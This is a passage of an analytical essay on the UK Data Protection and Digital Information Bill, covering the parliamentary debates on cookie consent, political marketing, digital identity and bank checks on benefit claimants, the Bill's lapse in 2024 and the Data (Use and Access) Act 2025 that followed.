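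The new version went further than Peacock's compromise, which would have let a minister refuse a code once. It also kept the government's ability to give its view, the only part of the veto that Whittingdale had defended convincingly. By saying "perceived", he avoided admitting that the critics had been right in May. He cited no new evidence, and the objections he had listened to were the ones he had rejected in committee. The statement of strategic priorities stayed in the Bill.

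### Fewer cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a person's device, for example to remember a shopping basket or track someone from site to site. Under regulation 6 of PECR, a website must explain its cookies and get the user's consent unless a cookie is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Most sites do this with a banner. In April Whittingdale had called these banners "self-defeating", because people see so many of them that they press "yes" without reading.

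Nobody on the committee disagreed with clause 79, which would have removed the need for consent for several purposes that the government considered a low risk to privacy, including counting a site's visitors and installing security updates. Whittingdale argued on 23 May that the remaining consent banners would then mean something because they would relate to more intrusive uses (Hansard, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*).

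This is a sensible idea, but its value depends on how many banners it would have removed. Sites would still have needed consent to show adverts or track people across websites. A news site that relies on targeted advertising would have kept its banner, while a small site that only counted its visitors could have dropped it. Whittingdale acknowledged that the clause would not remove every banner. Peacock thought it would disappoint users who had heard ministers present it as one of the Bill's main achievements.

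Peacock also tried to narrow the exemption for visitor statistics, so that a site could use them without consent only to improve the user's experience. Whittingdale replied that businesses should be able to make improvements for their own purposes, such as changing a site's navigation to increase sales, or withdrawing a little-used feature even if this made the site worse for the people who used it. The site could share the statistics with others only to improve the service. Peacock withdrew her amendment.

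Advertisers wanted wider exemptions because most of their uses of cookies would still have needed consent. Privacy critics feared that the exemptions would already go too far. Peacock warned that unless the exemptions were built around users, the clause would end up "legitimising large networks of online surveillance". The warning seems too strong for a rule about counting visitors that restricted sharing. It is fairer as a criticism of the Secretary of State's power, in the same clause, to add exemptions by regulation.

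### Setting preferences once, in the browser

The more ambitious part of the clause, a new regulation 6B, would have let ministers set standards for browsers and similar tools so that people could choose their cookie preferences once and have every website respect them. This would have dealt with the advertising cookies that the exemptions did not cover.

Peacock wanted to delete it for three reasons. First, it could strengthen the large technology companies that own the browsers. Chris Combemale, head of the Data and Marketing Association, had told the committee that central control by browsers "certainly would give even greater market control to those companies". Second, it could come between publishers and their readers, because a browser might override a consent that a reader had given directly to a site, leaving it unclear who would be liable. Third, some, including the industry's trade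 body, techUK, doubted that the technology was ready.

These were largely the arguments of the industry, which had another reason to dislike the idea, since many people would presumably refuse tracking everywhere if they could do it with one click. Peacock had sided with privacy critics against business on the exemptions, but her position on regulation 6B suited the advertisers. Her point about competition could still be right, and the Conservative Damian Collins raised it too, noting that Google's Chrome had 77% of the desktop browser market and over 60% across all devices.

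Whittingdale said he "entirely" agreed with Collins. He responded with an amendment requiring ministers to consult the Competition and Markets Authority before they made any regulations. The regulations would also have needed a vote in both Houses. Peacock welcomed the amendment but did not think it was enough. A duty to consult does not oblige ministers to take the advice, and Whittingdale said little about publishers except that he wanted the rules to be fair to them.

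Whittingdale's better argument, made only in passing, was that companies could develop browser controls without any regulations, and that without standards those controls might give users too little choice. Deleting regulation 6B would have left Google's power intact while removing one means of directing how Google used it. Peacock's point that MPs were legislating for a technology they had not seen was fair, but the regulations would have come back to Parliament once there was a technology to examine. She lost the vote by 8 to 4.

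The Bill would also have sharply raised the maximum fine under PECR, to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's annual turnover, whichever was higher, the same as under the UK GDPR. The regulator could also have acted against nuisance callers for calls that nobody answered. Labour backed the higher fines, although Peacock wanted similar action on scam calls from overseas.

### "Switching off" marketing rules before an election

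PECR also restricts marketing by email, text and phone. Businesses can send electronic marketing to existing customers unless they opt out, and clause 82 would have let charities and political parties do the same with people who had shown an interest in their aims. Labour accepted this. Clause 83 would have let ministers exempt politicians, parties and referendum campaigners from direct marketing rules altogether for "democratic engagement".

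Whittingdale told the committee on 23 May that the government did not intend to use the power immediately. Peacock asked what exemptions he had in mind, and he offered to write to her. The committee then approved the clause. Two days later, Whittingdale (2023) wrote in *Letter from John Whittingdale MP as DSIT Minister* that a future government might, for example, encourage engagement before an election by temporarily "switching off" some of the rules, such as the one on marketing by electronic mail.

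Peacock should have had this answer before the committee approved the clause, because it shows the problem with the power: ministers would decide whether to relax the rules when they were themselves about to fight the election. The letter listed safeguards: people could still opt out, ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner and consider the effect on privacy, and both Houses would have to approve the regulations. But a government with a Commons majority can usually win such a vote there, and an opt-out helps only after the first message has arrived. Whittingdale argued that high turnout is essential to a healthy democracy, but he gave no evidence that the marketing rules were keeping anyone from voting.

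### Digital identity and who would oversee it

Part 2 of the Bill covered digital verification services, which electronically prove a person's identity, or facts about them, at their request. Someone renting a flat might use one instead of showing the landlord a passport. The government was already running a trial version of the scheme, and the Bill would have put the scheme into law.

The Secretary of State would publish a trust framework of rules and standards for digital identity providers. An independent auditor would certify that a provider met them, and the provider could then apply to join a public register and display a trust mark. Public bodies could share information with registered providers to help with checks. In November the government added "supplementary codes", extra rules for particular uses such as checking a person's right to work or rent. By then 41 providers had certificates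 for those two checks.

Labour supported the idea. Peacock cited evidence from Keith Rosser of the Better Hiring Institute, who had studied 70,000 hires and found that a digital identity check took an average of three and a half minutes. It saved about a week compared with meeting the employer to hand over documents. But the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Part 2 of the Data Protection & Digital Information Bill* (2023) that the existing scheme did not comply with the Bill as drafted.

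Onwurah asked who would be in charge. Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2023) records Whittingdale's reply, on the afternoon of 18 May, that the new Office for Digital Identities and Attributes would be a team of civil servants in his own department. It would not be independent, and he saw no particular need for it to be. It was also not a regulator, "because the use of digital identities is not mandatory", so it would not impose fines or resolve individual complaints.

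Whittingdale (2023) gave a fuller defence four days later in *Letter to Chi Onwurah MP*. He pointed out that the certification process was independent even if the office was not, and said the government would look for a permanent home for the office as the market developed. That is a fair reply about decisions to certify providers, but the office's officials would also have advised on whether to remove a failing provider from the register. The letter gave the office's primary purpose as supporting the development of the market, so they might have been slow to punish the companies in it.

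Peacock was more concerned about privacy and asked why the Bill left out nine identity assurance principles that the government's own advisory group had drawn up in 2014. They covered consent, transparency, collecting as little data as possible and settling disputes. Whittingdale said that privacy was already central to the trust framework. In the afternoon he said he looked forward to debating the framework's detail with her "when it comes forward", and she expected it to arrive in regulations that Parliament could examine. His letter of 25 May corrected this, because the Bill gave ministers no power to put the framework into secondary legislation. Ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner and review the framework every year, but they could later rewrite it, including the privacy standards Whittingdale relied on, without a vote by MPs.

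### Voluntary for whom?

Peacock also asked for an assurance that digital verification would never be the only option. She cited a warning from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, that it was not practical for some vulnerable and marginalised people. Older people might not know the technology, and others could not afford a phone or broadband. Whittingdale replied that "none of this is mandatory" and that people could choose whether to use the services.

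Labour's Dawn Butler tried again in November, asking Whittingdale to confirm that no services would rely on digital identity checks. He told her that the framework was voluntary, with "no compulsory or mandatory element to the use of digital identity". The Conservative David Davis, a former cabinet minister, wanted people to have a guaranteed offline alternative.

Whittingdale was right that the Bill did not force anyone to have a digital identity. But Peacock and Butler had asked whether an employer, landlord or bank could insist on one, and his answers did not rule that out. When he explained the new rules for right-to-work and right-to-rent checks, he said they did not change the processes "available to employers and landlords". So the employer or landlord would still choose the method, and a tenant who wanted to show a passport would need the landlord's agreement.

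He also told MPs that digital checks were cheaper than manual ones. If so, businesses had a good reason to stop offering manual checks, and the better the scheme worked, the less voluntary it would become for people who could not use it. Whittingdale could have argued that guaranteeing an offline option would cost businesses too much, or that small landlords should not have to run two systems. Instead he repeated that the scheme was voluntary. He had also used that claim to justify leaving oversight to civil servants who could not fine anyone, so the case for light oversight was weaker too.

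## Late amendments, the lapse of May 2024 and the law that followed

More than six months passed between the Bill's committee and report stages in the Commons. On 16 November 2023 Whittingdale met Labour's Sir Chris Bryant and, by Bryant's account, told him to expect only a few minor and technical amendments. The government then tabled about 240 amendments.

The government published its amendments on Thursday 23 November 2023, six days before the debate. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Amendment to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* and North East Technology Park's *Changes to data protection laws to unlock post-Brexit opportunity* (2023), a copy of the government's announcement, both give that date. Kowalski and Hunt (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill moves to the House of Lords*, give the day before the debate, which looks like a mistake. By 29 November,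 the day of the debate, the amendment paper was 156 pages long. Patrick Grady of the SNP told MPs that it had been ten pages long a week earlier.

Bryant opened that day's business by moving that the Bill go back to committee. According to Streetguide's transcript, he said the government was adding 38 new clauses and two new schedules, and MPs had one afternoon to consider them all. The government had tabled its amendments so late that MPs could vote for or against them but could not get a vote on their own changes to them. The day before, he had offered ministers a deal under which Labour would have the Bill out of committee in a fortnight and it could go to the Lords by Christmas with all parties' support.

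Whittingdale answered that the committee had already examined the Bill in depth, and that Bryant perhaps regretted having missed it. He said that the vast majority of the amendments were technical, that many followed from others, and that "one or two address new aspects".

Whittingdale was probably right that most of the amendments were technical. But the committee could not have examined clauses that did not exist in May. "One or two" was also too low, since his own speech that afternoon covered a power to get data on benefit claimants' bank accounts, a national register of underground pipes and cables, longer retention of fingerprints and DNA by counter-terrorism police, and preserving social media data after a child's suicide.

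Some of the late amendments were easy to defend. Whittingdale pointed out that police could indefinitely keep the biometrics of someone convicted of shoplifting in the UK, but not those of a terrorist convicted abroad. Labour broadly agreed with the change. But MPs also asked questions whose answers a committee could have waited for. When Bryant asked about Russia's abuse of Interpol notices, Whittingdale said the Home Office would have heard the point, and when Carol Monaghan asked whether hostile actors could use the map of pipes and cables, he offered to send her details.

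MPs rejected Bryant's motion by 209 votes to 275. Two Conservatives, David Davis and Marcus Fysh, voted for it. The Commons amendments lengthened the Bill from 224 pages to 300, according to *UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

### Bank data on benefit claimants

The most contested addition came from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Under a 1992 Act, the department could already demand a person's bank details, but only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that that person had committed or intended to commit a benefit offence. New schedule 1 would have removed the need for suspicion and let the DWP require banks to check benefit claimants' accounts in bulk and report those that showed signs of fraud or error. For example, people with savings above £16,000 cannot normally get universal credit, so a bank might have had to list customers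 who claimed it and held more than that. The department would then have looked into the people on the list.

Whittingdale told MPs that the DWP had overpaid £8.3 billion through fraud and error in 2022-23, and that undeclared assets were a major area of loss. He expected the power to save about £500 million by the end of 2028-29, equal to 6% of the overpayment in 2022-23 alone.

He also said the measure was not new, because the government had announced it in a fraud plan in May 2022. That made the timing harder to excuse, since ministers had introduced two versions of the Bill after the plan, in July 2022 and March 2023, without including the power. Grady asked why it had not been in the original draft, or at least been proposed in committee. Whittingdale said ministers had always meant to introduce it when a suitable bill was available, although this Bill had been available for over eight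 months.

Labour's Stephen Timms, who chaired the Work and Pensions Committee, asked whether the power extended to the bank accounts of people on the state pension. Whittingdale said its purpose was "narrowly focused" on claimants who might have considerable assets, and that it would not let anyone go through the contents of their accounts. Bryant repeated the question, and Whittingdale said that the state pension "will not currently be an area of focus". Bryant then cited the House of Commons Library's conclusion that the Bill did cover pensioners. Whittingdale replied that the DWP did not intend to focus on them. Timms asked for an example of when the department would need a pensioner's bank data to tackle fraud, and got the same assurance.

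The answer to Timms's first question was evidently yes. If the schedule had excluded the state pension, Whittingdale could have said so instead of describing the department's intentions. Those intentions could change, as the word "currently" suggested. Entitlement to the state pension does not depend on savings, so it is hard to see what the government would have lost by excluding it.

Davis wanted to stop fraud but objected to the checks on principle. He said he knew of no other case in which the state sought to "put people under surveillance without prior suspicion", and he asked for tighter limits. Whittingdale said that he shared the concern and would be happy to talk further, and that people on benefits had to meet the conditions for them. Those conditions justify checking claimants, but Davis was asking why the checks should begin before anyone suspected them. A reasonable answer is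 that the department has no grounds to suspect claimants whose savings are well hidden. Whittingdale came close to this when he said that existing powers could not deal with undeclared assets, but he did not explain why bulk checks were a proportionate remedy.

MPs approved the schedule by 274 votes to 52. Connected by Data counted only seven Labour MPs and no Conservatives among the 52, so Davis did not vote against it.

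### Third reading and the Lords

Bryant lost his remaining votes by similar margins. One of his amendments would have removed the power to relax marketing rules for political campaigning. He quoted Whittingdale's letter about "switching off" the rules before an election and asked, "does anyone else smell a rat?" The amendment failed by 194 votes to 275.

Another amendment would have kept the existing definition of "high-risk" data use. The Bill required organisations to keep records only of high-risk uses but did not define the term. Whittingdale said the amendment would restore a burden the government was trying to remove. Yet having to work out which uses are high-risk is also a burden for a small firm, and Bryant said the ICO wanted a definition in the Bill too. Bryant lost the vote by 198 to 275.

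The Bill passed its third reading by 269 votes to 31. The SNP voted against it, and Grady said that by the government's assessment companies would save an average of just £82 a year. Labour said it supported the Bill but abstained. It hoped the Lords would improve the bank-data power, although Labour's Bryant had said at the start of the afternoon that he was "sick of abdicating responsibility" to them.

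Viscount Camrose, a minister in the science department, sponsored the Bill in the Lords, according to UK Parliament. Peers held their second reading on 19 December 2023, the last day before their Christmas break, as Connected by Data noted, but did not start their committee stage until 20 March 2024. The government sent them another batch of amendments and, in a letter about the committee stage, again described the changes as "largely technical".

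One of those amendments extended the government's clause on coroners' access to information about a dead child's online activity from suspected suicides to all child deaths. This met a request from November, when Layla Moran raised the case of Breck Bednar, who was groomed and murdered. His family wanted coroners to have this access in cases like his, and Whittingdale had promised to keep working on it.

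The bank-data power met more serious resistance. UK Parliament's list of Lords amendments shows that four peers, including a Labour peer and a Conservative, gave notice that they would oppose it outright. They were Baroness Kidron, Baroness Chakrabarti, Lord Anderson of Ipswich and Lord Kamall. Baroness Sherlock, for Labour, proposed that Parliament should at least have to approve the list of working-age benefits the power covered. The last version of the Bill was the committee's, dated 25 April.

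### Why nobody rescued the Bill

Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, and Parliament's session ended two days later. MPs had carried the Bill over into a new session in November 2023, and Westminster Brief's page on the Bill lists a further carry-over motion on 7 February 2024. A carried-over bill normally lapses a year after its first reading unless MPs extend the deadline, which was presumably the purpose of the February motion. But carry-over works only between sessions of the same Parliament. Every unfinished bill falls when Parliament is dissolved, and a new government that wants the measures has to introduce them again.

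The Bill's only chance of passing was the "wash-up", the last days before an election, when the parties agree which bills to hurry through. techUK's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls ahead of the UK General Election* (2024) reported the trade body's "understanding" that the Bill fell because members of the Lords could not agree how to proceed with the bank-data amendments. This account is second-hand, and techUK had opposed those amendments, but it is consistent with the notices that peers had tabled in committee.

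Lack of time alone probably does not explain why the Bill fell. It still needed a report stage and third reading in the Lords, and MPs would then have had to accept the Lords' changes. But the Media Bill, which the parties agreed on, also had Lords stages left when Sunak called the election, and it became law two days later, on 24 May. Ministers could presumably have offered to drop the bank-data schedule to save the rest of the data Bill, since Labour supported it as a whole. Either they were unwilling to give up the schedule or they cared more about getting other bills through.

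The techUK account of why the Bill did not survive the wash-up is probably right, but delay explains why the Bill was still unfinished by then. The government let six months pass before report stage and another three between second reading and committee in the Lords. The fortnight in committee that Bryant wanted would have added very little to that delay, and might have settled the dispute over bank data before time ran out.

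### What the 2025 Act kept and changed

Labour won the election and brought back much of the Bill as the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025. Bryant, by then the minister for data protection, took it through the Commons. Rijo (2026), in *Data (Use and Access) Act*, reported that almost all of the Act's data protection provisions were in force by November 2026.

Labour kept the scheme for automated decisions that it had criticised. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces article 22 with articles 22A to 22D. Since 5 February 2026, most organisations have not needed any of the three old grounds to make a significant automated decision, provided it involves no special category data. This change covers the recruitment agency in Peacock's example, unless the agency's prediction counts as health data. The Act does not include Bryant's 2023 amendment, which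 would have extended the safeguards to partly automated decisions.

Labour narrowed ministers' powers. Ministers can add safeguards, specify how and when organisations must provide them, and rule out measures that fall short, but their regulations on safeguards "may not amend Article 22C", so they cannot weaken the list in that article. They can also set the deadline that Peacock and Monaghan had wanted for informing people. But ministers can still decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

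Whittingdale had told the committee that ICO guidance would explain such terms. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the ICO opened its consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026, nearly two months after the rules took effect.

The cookie rules changed on the same day in February, but by less than Whittingdale had hoped in 2023. Websites no longer need consent for cookies that collect statistics about how people use the site, adapt its appearance to a visitor's stated preferences, or help in an emergency. Sites that collect statistics must offer a simple, free way to object. Advertising cookies still need consent, and people still have to make their choices site by site.

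Ministers can add exemptions by regulation, and in May 2026 the ICO advised them to allow some low-risk advertising without consent, such as adverts matched to a page's content. Ministers had not proposed any such regulations by November. The higher fines the Bill had proposed for breaking the cookie and marketing rules took effect in February. Labour left out the power to relax marketing rules for political campaigning.

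The regulator's new objectives took effect on 20 August 2025, according to GOV.UK's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* (2025), a guide to the Act's commencement. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that the new body took over on 30 September 2026 under its new board. Paul Arnold, who had given evidence alongside Edwards in 2023, became interim chief executive, and the government was still looking for a chair. Stephanie Peacock, the minister who welcomed the change, had opposed the statement of strategic priorities in committee. Labour had dropped that statement, and it did not revive the veto over codes that Whittingdale had removed.

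The Commission started in difficult circumstances. Nandy (2026), the Secretary of State responsible, told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that an investigation had upheld multiple allegations about the conduct of the former Information Commissioner, who then resigned. She appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to examine the wider organisation, including its relationship with the department. In 2023, MPs had worried mostly about ministers interfering with the regulator and said little about how it governed itself. The resignation is a better argument for replacing a single Commissioner with a board than any they heard at the time.

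The digital identity provisions changed least. Most of the scheme became law on 1 December 2025, and the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes runs it, as Whittingdale had planned. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government partly departed from voluntary use by saying that people would need a new state digital ID to prove their right to work, but it retreated from this in January 2026.

Labour took the bank-data power out of the data legislation and put a version of it in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025. Banks must still check accounts without prior suspicion of the account holders, which was Davis's objection. But the checks begin with universal credit, employment and support allowance and pension credit, and exclude the state pension.
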